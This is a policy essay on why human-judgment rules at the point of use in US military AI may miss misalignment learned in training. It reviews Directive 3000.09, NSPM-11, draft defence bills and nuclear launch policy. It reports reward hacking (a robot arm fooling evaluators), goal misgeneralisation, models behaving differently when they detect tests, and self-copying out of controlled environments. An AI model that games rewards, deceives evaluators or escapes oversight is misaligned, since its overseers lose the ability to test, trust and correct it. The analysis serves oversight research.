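# Human control at the point of use and AI misalignment that arises during development

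## What point-of-use control is and where misalignment begins

Human control at the point of use is an approach to governing AI in the armed forces. The point of use is the moment when somebody acts on the output of a fielded system, such as when a crew fires on a target, a commander gives an order, or a head of state launches a missile. A human-judgment requirement is a rule that a person must be able to exercise judgment over such an action, most often the use of force. Governments and campaigners have argued over the wording of these rules for more than a decade, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. As AI models have grown more capable, the rules have also become an answer to a different worry, that people could lose control of the models themselves.

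Critics of that answer object that a model acquires its goals, or whatever it has in place of goals, during training, often long before any soldier sees it. If those goals are wrong, the model may do damage while the developer is still testing it or using it in-house, in which case a decision at the point of use comes too late or never arises.

The usual slogan for human control is "a human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who takes part directly in a decision, from a person on the loop, who supervises a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a person out of the loop, who has no part in it. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, wants the Pentagon to drop all three terms. Which label applies depends on which process one calls the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on it if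 the loop is keeping distance from the car ahead. The label also sets no standard for what the person does, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop. The terms all concern the period when the system is running, and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that "human oversight" also usually refers to people who watch over a system during that period.

### From data to use

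By the time it runs in the field, a model has a long history. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, break the making of a general-purpose model into stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. For a commercial model that ends up in military hands, with the buyer's own steps added, the order is roughly this:

| Stage | What happens | Does a human-judgment requirement act? |
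|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers collect, clean and filter text, images and other examples | No |
| Pre-training | Over weeks or months the model picks up patterns from billions or trillions of examples | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards some outputs and penalises others, which shifts the model towards whatever scores well | No |
| Evaluation | The developer, and sometimes outside testers, check what the model can do and how it behaves | No |
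| Internal deployment | The developer's staff put the model to work inside the company, often before a release or without one | No |
| Purchase | A defence ministry selects the model and signs a contract | Only if the buyer writes one in |
| Adaptation | Engineers fine-tune the model, connect it to military data and build the screens that operators will see | Indirectly: the design has to leave a person room to decide |
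| Fielding | A unit receives the system after verification and testing, the checks that it meets its specification and works under realistic conditions | Indirectly, if the checks include the operator's part |
| Use | Somebody acts on the output | Yes |

In practice, developers go back and forth between reinforcement learning and tests until the results satisfy them, and they keep updating models after release, so a fielded system can change while operators are using it. The most important distinction in the table is who owns each stage. A company owns the first five. No officer takes part in them, and outsiders know little about them, especially internal deployment, where, as Bengio and colleagues point out, people outside the firm neither use the system nor understand it.

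Not every entry in the last column is a no, as defenders of these rules rightly point out. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires testing before fielding as well as human judgment afterwards. But the two can be only weakly connected. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a targeting programme and found no fixed point at which anyone must verify that human oversight will technically work before the programme leaves the planning phase.

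As systems become more autonomous, human control also has to happen earlier. In a scale from the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop*, people exercise authority over a system that selects and acts within a set mission when they design and authorize it. For highly autonomous systems, the scale emphasizes validation before deployment, institutional control and limits in doctrine, because nobody exercises judgment at the moment of action.

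### Two ways to learn the wrong thing

A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or operators intended. The term concerns the outcome its behaviour tends towards, and does not imply that the system is malicious or conscious.

One common origin of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment that OpenAI reported in 2017. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to the evaluators like a successful grasp. Human judgment was part of the training from the start, and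 the arm learned to satisfy that judgment instead of grasping the object.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a model learns the wrong goal even though the reward is correct. This is possible because two different goals can earn the same reward throughout training. The standard example is an agent trained to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to head right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand edge. No number of tests on the original courses could have shown which goal the agent had learned, because both goals led to the same behaviour there.

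Both experiments used simple systems, so it is reasonable to doubt that they tell us much about large language models. CNAS responds by pointing to a change in training methods. Until late 2024, a language model's abilities came mostly from learning to predict text. Since then, a growing share has come from reinforcement learning that directly rewards finished tasks, such as solving a problem or writing working code. This training reinforces anything that raises the score, including exploiting any loopholes the developers haven't closed. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were markedly prone to this reward hacking, but later models from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less, so developers can counteract the pressure and sometimes have.

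### Why it is neither a bug nor sabotage

Armies have long dealt with two related problems, unreliable equipment and enemy interference. CNAS's central claim is that misalignment differs from both and that armies need to address it separately when testing and buying systems.

Take unreliability first. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. The battery had the right objective and failed at it. With a fault like that, greater capability helps. With a misaligned system it may do the reverse: if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a sharper version finds more of them. The errors also tend to add up. A mediocre logistics program wastes some fuel here and there, while one that optimises for the wrong quantity leans the same way every time and can build a weakness into the whole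 supply system. (These are CNAS's hypothetical cases. They show what the distinction means, and they are not evidence that any fielded system has such a fault.)

Misalignment can stay hidden during development, and this is the difference that matters most for human control. A wrong objective may produce correct-looking behaviour under every condition that testers try, as the coin agent's did. Language models may also notice that they are being tested. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. Misaligned behaviour became more frequent when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, so a good result on such a test is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears.

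Sabotage is harder to distinguish from misalignment. An adversary can plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, and the result may look just like misalignment from the outside. CNAS acknowledges that many of the same tools can detect both. But misalignment can arise without an adversary, and vetting suppliers and guarding training data against intruders will not prevent a fault that engineers train in by accident.

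Sources differ on which failures count as misalignment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment in military terms as the fit between a system's behaviour and the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. It counts invented facts and biased analysis as alignment problems, though a narrower definition would often class them as ordinary unreliability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that the same failure can fit both descriptions. Its example is a launch on a cold morning with a rubber seal that could not withstand the cold, where one can fault either the goal of launching that day or the limits of the seal. Distinguishing misalignment from unreliability is still useful because the remedies differ. More capability and more tests of the same kind will usually improve an unreliable system, but they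 may only increase people's confidence in a misaligned one.

Whether a model is misaligned also depends on whose intention counts. Bengio and colleagues say this can vary with the context, from developers and users to society as a whole. If a model refuses a commander's order because its developer trained it to, it is aligned with the developer's intention but misaligned with the commander's.

### Degrees of losing control

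A misaligned system isn't necessarily out of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently. Writers disagree about how severe a situation must be to count. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill introduced by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025 includes much milder criteria, such as a system departing from its operators' rules.

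Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, try to make room for both kinds of usage. The authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and divided the field into three degrees:

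- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. They fall below the level of economic damage at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage or suffering that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Human extinction is the authors' example.

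Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough. They used economic impact as a proxy for both axes, so the scale ranks scenarios without measuring them. They add that a plain malfunction could also cause a loss of control, which people who worry about misalignment sometimes overlook. Solving the alignment problem would not remove that danger.

According to Bengio and colleagues, a severe loss of control requires a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that the systems then in use posed no immediate risk of this kind, and they reported wide disagreement among experts about the future. Requiring human judgment limits the opportunity, because the system may not act until a person agrees, but it doesn't change the model's capability or propensity.

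### The argument against relying on the point of use

One can set the critics' case out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. A human-judgment requirement acts mainly at the moment when a person acts on the output of a fielded system.
2. A model can become misaligned in training and still pass its tests.
3. A misaligned model can do harm during evaluation or internal deployment, when no such requirement applies.
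4. When the fault survives to the point of use, the person there often lacks the time or the evidence to detect it.

Therefore, requiring human judgment at the point of use cannot by itself prevent the harm that misalignment causes, and some controls must act earlier.

These premises come from different camps. DiNapoli argues that talk of the loop focuses attention on use and away from design and testing. His example is a collision in August 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, and the captain faced a homicide charge. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. People were in the loop throughout, and they still didn't stop a design fault from contributing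 to the collision. The steering system had no learned goals, so the case supports DiNapoli's point about design but doesn't show whether it extends to misalignment.

CNAS is the source of the claim about training and much of the claim about harm before fielding. It singles out models that copy themselves to outside computers and models that help to build their successors. It had little evidence for self-copying when it wrote, and says this was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025 because models lacked the skill to escape reasonably secured environments. The claim about harm before fielding therefore depends on any incidents that have occurred since. CNAS does not criticize human-judgment rules, and its recommendations concern how the government evaluates and buys models.

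The last premise has the widest support, some of it from people who aren't worried about misalignment. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, calls the human in the loop a false comfort because of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output even against contrary evidence. In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, the business-ethics scholar Michael Santoro imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat from a white van and then see a white van. Someone has to decide how to balance the risk of missing an attack against the risk of killing civilians, and Santoro thinks a tired soldier with only seconds to act is the wrong person. He thinks commanders should set the balance in advance and build it into the system, while operators watch for signs that the whole system is drifting. He answers the objection that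 combat is too varied for any model by arguing that a situation too novel for the model will probably be too novel for the soldier as well.

That is a good argument against last-second vetoes. But it is incomplete as a remedy for misalignment, because it assumes that a well-designed system will carry out the balance its designers chose, and a system whose goals have misgeneralised doesn't. DiNapoli's argument has the same problem. He cites a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and endorses the view that the engineers who wrote its software really make its targeting decisions. This is plausible for hand-written rules, but nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. DiNapoli replies that people can come to understand a system through extensive testing without knowing its inner workings, much as Kepler described the motion of the planets before Newton explained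 it. But planets move the same way whether or not an astronomer is watching, and the results on test awareness suggest that one cannot assume a language model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### What the rules were for

Defenders can accept all four premises and still deny that the rules have failed. Human-judgment requirements are meant to establish who is morally and legally responsible when a machine kills. Kathleen Hicks stated the American position as US deputy defence secretary, in a sentence reprinted by War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross, whom DiNapoli quotes, bases this responsibility on the law of war. Humans apply that law and must obey it, so the decision to kill must stay with them. These arguments are not about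 how machines learn, and a rule that ensures a human is responsible for a strike has done its job even if it does nothing about a fault in training.

A person can also be responsible for a system without controlling it, even in normal operation. Kahn describes the catapult launch of an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier. Pilots are told to keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer handles the launch better and manual correction makes a crash more likely, but the pilot remains responsible. In Kahn's view, the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible, and armed forces will assign blame for accidents with autonomous systems as they already do for ships that run aground.

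Two further points support the defenders of point-of-use control. Withholding permission to act is a safeguard, because a model that can only recommend has fewer ways to do damage than one that can act. The *Playbook* from Apollo Research itself recommends giving a system the fewest permissions that its task needs. Accountability for how a system is used can also improve its development, because a commander who will have to answer for a strike has a reason to ask hard questions about testing. The Red Cross also doubts that human control in development and deployment can make up for little or no control while a weapon is selecting and attacking targets.

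The remaining dispute is factual. Kahn says the main risks of military AI come from how people use it, and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology. CNAS thinks a model can have a serious fault before anyone uses it.

### When a human decision can stop the harm

Both sides could be right about different cases, so it makes sense to consider each case separately. Here, a pathway is the sequence of events that leads from a fault in an AI system to harm. A control reaches a pathway if a decision it requires could stop the harm. A human decision at the point of use can do that only if four conditions all hold. These conditions are meant for comparing the cases that follow and are not part of any published test. A rule that doesn't meet them may still do what its authors wanted.

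The first condition is that a person must decide before the harm occurs. The operator of the rocket-defence gun certifies the target, but has so little time before the gun fires that some observers count the operator as out of the loop. Harm during a company's own tests cannot meet this condition, because it occurs before the point of use.

The next condition is that the rule applies to the decision in question. The Pentagon's directive, for example, governs weapon systems and exempts software that is not part of one, even when that software suggests what to strike. An officer may well review such a suggestion carefully, but that would be because of the officer's own diligence or some other rule.

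The person also needs evidence to tell a sound output from a misaligned one, and this condition is probably the hardest to meet. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes overseers who are present but oversee nothing, because they have to move too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or work in an institution that values speed over checking. Better habits would help with some of that. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the machine's errors when correcting took extra effort. They also cite a more troubling result: feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators but no more accurate. Even an attentive person with plenty of time can fail in that situation, as the people watching the robotic arm did. DiNapoli objects that control doesn't require a person to redo the machine's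 work, any more than a conductor has to play every instrument. That is fair, but the person still has to be able to notice errors, as a conductor can hear a wrong note.

Finally, refusing to act on a model's output has to stop the harm. If an analyst rejects one bad target, the civilians at that address are safe, but whatever the model learned in training still shapes the next list of targets. If a model has already copied itself to computers outside its operators' control, they have lost most of their means to change it or shut it down, and refusing to act on its output changes very little.

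## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains one of the best-known requirements for human judgment. It says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, approved it in January 2023 to replace a directive from November 2012. It binds every organisation in the department and covers the design, development, purchase, testing and use of these weapons. Most of its 24 pages concern what must happen before any unit receives the weapon.

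### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that an operator sends against a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but one that may attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

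The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate levels", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Even so, the text makes clear that a person need not approve each engagement, although many people would expect that requirement.

The directive's wording requires that a weapon be designed to allow human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to exercise that judgment before each shot. "The use of force" also covers more than the shot. When senior officials review a proposed weapon, they look for room for human judgment in planning as well as in operation. A commander who decides that a drone may hunt for missile launchers in a certain valley between midnight and four has exercised some judgment over the use of force, even if nobody looks at what the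 drone finds there. The strongest evidence is that the directive contains an approval procedure for weapons that, by its own definition, choose targets without an operator, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every engagement.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) saw this as a fault. It accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

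The people who use these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input. Its controls must show operators which actions the system will take by itself and how to switch functions off.

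These are real constraints, and a limit on time and area holds even if the software is faulty. But they change what the person judges. An officer who approves each strike can reject a proposed target, while one who activates an autonomous weapon commits in advance to whatever it selects within its bounds and has to rely on what somebody learned about the weapon earlier.

### Duties that apply before fielding

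Defenders of the directive have a good answer to the charge that it acts only at the moment of firing, because it also sets requirements for design. The services must design weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and must use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The Department of Defense defines failure as any inability to perform as intended or designed. Its examples include coding errors, jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. They do not include a wrongly learned goal, but the list is open-ended and the definition is broad enough to cover one.

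The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which require staff to have an appropriate understanding of how an AI capability was developed and to be able to deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

The directive's section on verification and testing requires two kinds of tests for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon: developmental tests, while engineers are still working on it, and operational tests, under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to addressing misalignment. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. The testing requirement applies whichever purchasing process a programme uses, and whether or not the Pentagon's central test officials oversee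 it.

Testers have to verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so their tests are only as thorough as the written requirements. For the parts of a weapon other than AI, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the drafting of concrete, testable requirements. For AI, the directive requires officials to develop testable requirements for the ethical principles and leaves guidance on testing practice to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The requirements are probably split this way because it is hard to write a specification for a neural network. Officials can require a radar to detect an object of a given size at a given distance, but it is much less obvious how to specify that a network has learned the right goal.

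After the first round of operational tests, testers must check that the weapon's critical safety features still work whenever the system is changed. They also look for new operating states, meaning conditions the weapon could not previously be in, and may have to test the whole system again. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. This is useful for software built on a commercial model whose developer keeps updating it.

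Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

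Before development, the reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and comes with adequate plans for testing. Before fielding, they check the test results and verify that operators can exercise judgment with the weapon, that a monitoring regime exists, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Government lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If the officials refuse approval, the programme cannot go ahead. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision mostly clarified this procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to advise programmes, and added no major new limits.

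The directive already requires human decisions long before anyone fires, and a critic who ignores them is criticizing a weaker policy than the real one. But it is doubtful whether those decisions would expose a goal that a model had learned elsewhere. The directive uses the word "training" many times, always about people such as operators and testers. No clause covers how a supplier trained a model or what behaviour the supplier rewarded. The closest is the duty to understand the development process, but that duty falls on the department's staff, and a company may have done the relevant work years earlier.

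### Where the directive stops

The directive requires its first senior review only before formal development, although it does not explicitly exempt early science and technology work and one clause has a senior official set research priorities for autonomy. For a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start engineering the actual product. For others, it begins after a preliminary design review, once the team has finished maturing the technology. By then the engineers may well have chosen a model and built prototypes around it. The review before fielding does not cover tests, exercises or experiments, because fielding means operational use. A prototype can therefore fly, and in principle fire on a range, without that approval.

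The directive also explicitly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that broke into an enemy's network for the Pentagon. It also excludes unarmed platforms, mines, and systems that are not weapon systems. That last category includes much of the decision-support software that recommends targets to a person.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the last exclusion. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote it, point out that an autonomous weapon is defined by what it does, which is to select and engage targets without an operator. Yet people apply the definition to the drone or the missile and overlook the software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of them. Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. They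 also urge the armed forces to start experimenting with autonomy at once, and they don't intend their proposal to slow things down. But it would extend the directive's testing duties to software where a fault could do far more damage than a fault in one drone.

Some weapons that do fall under the directive skip the senior reviews. The exemptions cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
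- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles and the like against objects such as incoming missiles
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects

All of these still have to undergo verification and testing. On paper, the same is true when the deputy defence secretary waives the senior reviews, which an official may request "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause covers the approvals before development and before fielding, but does not mention the testing section.

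### A drone with a commercial model

A hypothetical case shows how much of this would help. Suppose a company trains a model to search aerial images for missile launchers. Every training scene contains exactly one launcher, and the model earns a reward for pointing to it. As with the agent and the coin, two goals fit this reward equally well. The model could learn to point to a launcher or to whatever in the scene looks most like one, and it learns the second.

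A few years later a defence contractor buys the model and installs it in a small armed drone, which is to patrol an area, find launchers and destroy them without asking anyone. If there is a launcher in the area, the drone behaves perfectly. If there is none, it destroys the most launcher-like thing around, say a fuel truck. (This is more than an ordinary recognition error, since a sharper version of the model would do the same.)

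The directive doesn't apply while the company is training the model, because it binds the Department of Defense and the company isn't building a weapon. The company's engineers might not notice a problem either, since the model scores well and the reward is having the effect they wanted.

During the contractor's early work, the design duties already apply because the drone is being developed as an autonomous weapon, but no senior official has to review it yet. To test whether the drone can find launchers, the contractor flies prototypes at a range where someone has placed a launcher, and the drone finds it.

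At the review before formal development, the officials see a design and a test plan. Their duty to understand development processes gives them grounds to ask how the company trained the model. A reviewer who learned that every training scene contained a launcher might well ask what happens when there isn't one. Catching the problem at this stage would cost least. But the reviewer would have found only a gap in the test plan, and somebody would still have to run the test to learn what the model does. The reviewer would also need the company to have kept good records and be willing to share them.

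Developmental and operational testing is the step that could reveal the drone's goal, but only if the testers send it over an area with trucks and no launchers and see whether it attacks. The directive gives them good reasons to do so. It requires realistic conditions, and a real enemy hides its launchers, so real patrol areas will often have none. It also requires attention to unanticipated emergent behaviour. But it doesn't require this particular test. Somebody has to think of it, and somebody has to have written a requirement that counts destroying a truck in a valley with no launchers as a failure.

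The fault in this example is easy to find, because one well-chosen test flight exposes it. A large test programme could miss a goal that led the drone astray only under a rare combination of weather, terrain and enemy tactics. Faults would be even harder to find in a model that can distinguish tests from real missions. The evidence for this ability comes from large language models, and there is little reason to expect it in a small image-recognition model on a drone. It is a more serious concern for the software that directs a fleet, if developers build that software on a language model.

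The review before fielding adds little here, because the officials look at the test results and will miss the fault if the tests missed it. They also check that monitoring is in place and that engineers can reprogram the weapon, both of which will matter later.

Whether a human can prevent the harm at the point of use depends on the drone's mode. If the drone sends its operator a picture and waits for approval, the operator may recognise a fuel truck and refuse, provided the picture is clear and there is time to look. In autonomous mode, nobody sees the truck before the drone destroys it. The commander can still limit the harm, for example by keeping the drone away from roads that civilians use, but that does not reveal what the model has learned.

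After the strike, somebody may find the burnt-out truck and report it. The service's monitoring could then reveal a pattern, and engineers could retrain and retest the model. The new version needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover it.

Testing is the only step in the directive that could reveal a goal the company's model learned before the programme began, before that goal does harm in the field. Monitoring is the main step that could reveal it afterwards. The quality of testing and monitoring therefore matters more than the wording about human judgment.

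KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned one official from each of ten military AI projects, out of more than 300 under way. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about those tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons, so the survey does not measure compliance with the directive. But it does suggest that the monitoring in the drone example might not happen.

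### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, but did not announce the change or release the document. According to Bloomberg News, which reviewed a copy, a new chapter on the future describes current practice as a human initiating actions and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future war, and adversaries' progress in AI, may require completely autonomous systems.

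Bloomberg calls this the Pentagon's most explicit sign yet that it is focused on removing humans from life-and-death decisions. Bloomberg may be right about the direction, but the passages it quotes describe what may happen in the future. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A system that initiates actions while a person monitors it would not obviously conflict with Directive 3000.09, which already provides for autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision. But if such systems become normal, people will less often see a target before the weapon fires, and the tests will matter more.

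The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) came two months later, on 5 June. It gives the "Secretary of War", the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

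The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that the system pursues given objectives. This is much closer to the problem of wrongly learned goals than anything in the 2023 directive. Controllability means monitoring a system and correcting it when necessary. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to make material changes to an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so testers would at least know when the model has changed. Much of the rest is about speed. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available without delay, but it doesn't explain what to do when steerability takes time to establish.

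The ninety days from 5 June ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of an updated directive. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The 2023 text is the latest public version. People have argued about what an updated directive should say. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the definitions without replacing them, which sounds more modest than the expansion Bondar and Mande want.

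The department has meanwhile pressed for faster approvals in a related area, weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memorandum under which approving officials are to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

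Skipping a repeat review is reasonable for a gun that hasn't changed, but for a weapon that contains a learned model, it is safe only if a new version of the model counts as a material change. It is unclear from the press release whether it does. Some of these weapons will also qualify for the directive's exemption for operator-supervised defence of bases, so there will be no senior review to catch what the safety review misses.

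### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence policy bill, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, had pushed for a provision to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

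The draft does spell out what human judgment requires in practice. Operators must receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. In the drone example, investigators could use such records to find which picture led the drone to the truck. The logic would be harder to supply, because nobody can simply read a neural network's reasons from a log. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

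The draft's upstream provisions are more promising for addressing misalignment. They would write the directive's reviews into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish them by issuing a new directive. They would also set criteria for verification and testing, and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If five units each reported a drone nearly attacking a truck, the repository would reveal a pattern where a single report might look like a fluke.

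The House version has a comparable scheme. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, its programme for reporting AI incidents would cover problems from development, testing and procurement as well as operation. That could catch a fault in the contractor's trials, though the company's original training would probably still lie outside it. (The defence law for fiscal 2026 deals separately with how the Pentagon assesses AI models.)

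The Senate draft assigns much of this testing work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office also sets the directive's standards for realistic testing. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing is the only step that could have found the drone's fault before anyone fielded the drone.

The bill has moved slowly. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved it 18 to 9. A motion to open debate in the full Senate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, with Democrats objecting to the level of spending and to military action involving Iran. The House passed its own version 219 to 206 on 22 July.

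Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and that Democrats were about to take control of both. Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Pentagon officials were planning for either outcome. According to a 30 November memo on a proposed command for autonomous warfare, quoted in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a final text or a signed law, and the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons remains a committee proposal.

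## Human approval of machine advice on nuclear launch and target selection

Human control at the point of use should work for nuclear weapons if it works anywhere. In the United States, only the president may order their use, and no president has done so since 1945. Whoever faces that decision won't have forty similar ones waiting, as an officer checking drone targets might. Several governments have also explicitly promised to keep the decision under human control.

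### What governments have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made the statement. An official Chinese summary repeated the point, Dawn reported. The promise still appears only in summaries of the meeting, and the American summary doesn't define human control or give either country a way to check on the other.

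A related policy became American law in December 2024, as Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The section begins by supporting the use of AI in early-warning networks and in planning, but it also states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard is the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", which presumably means that a launch cannot follow merely because nobody objected in time. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement from an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, describes the intended bargain as letting AI support early warning while leaving final authorization to a person. The section is a declaration of policy, with no penalties or inspections.

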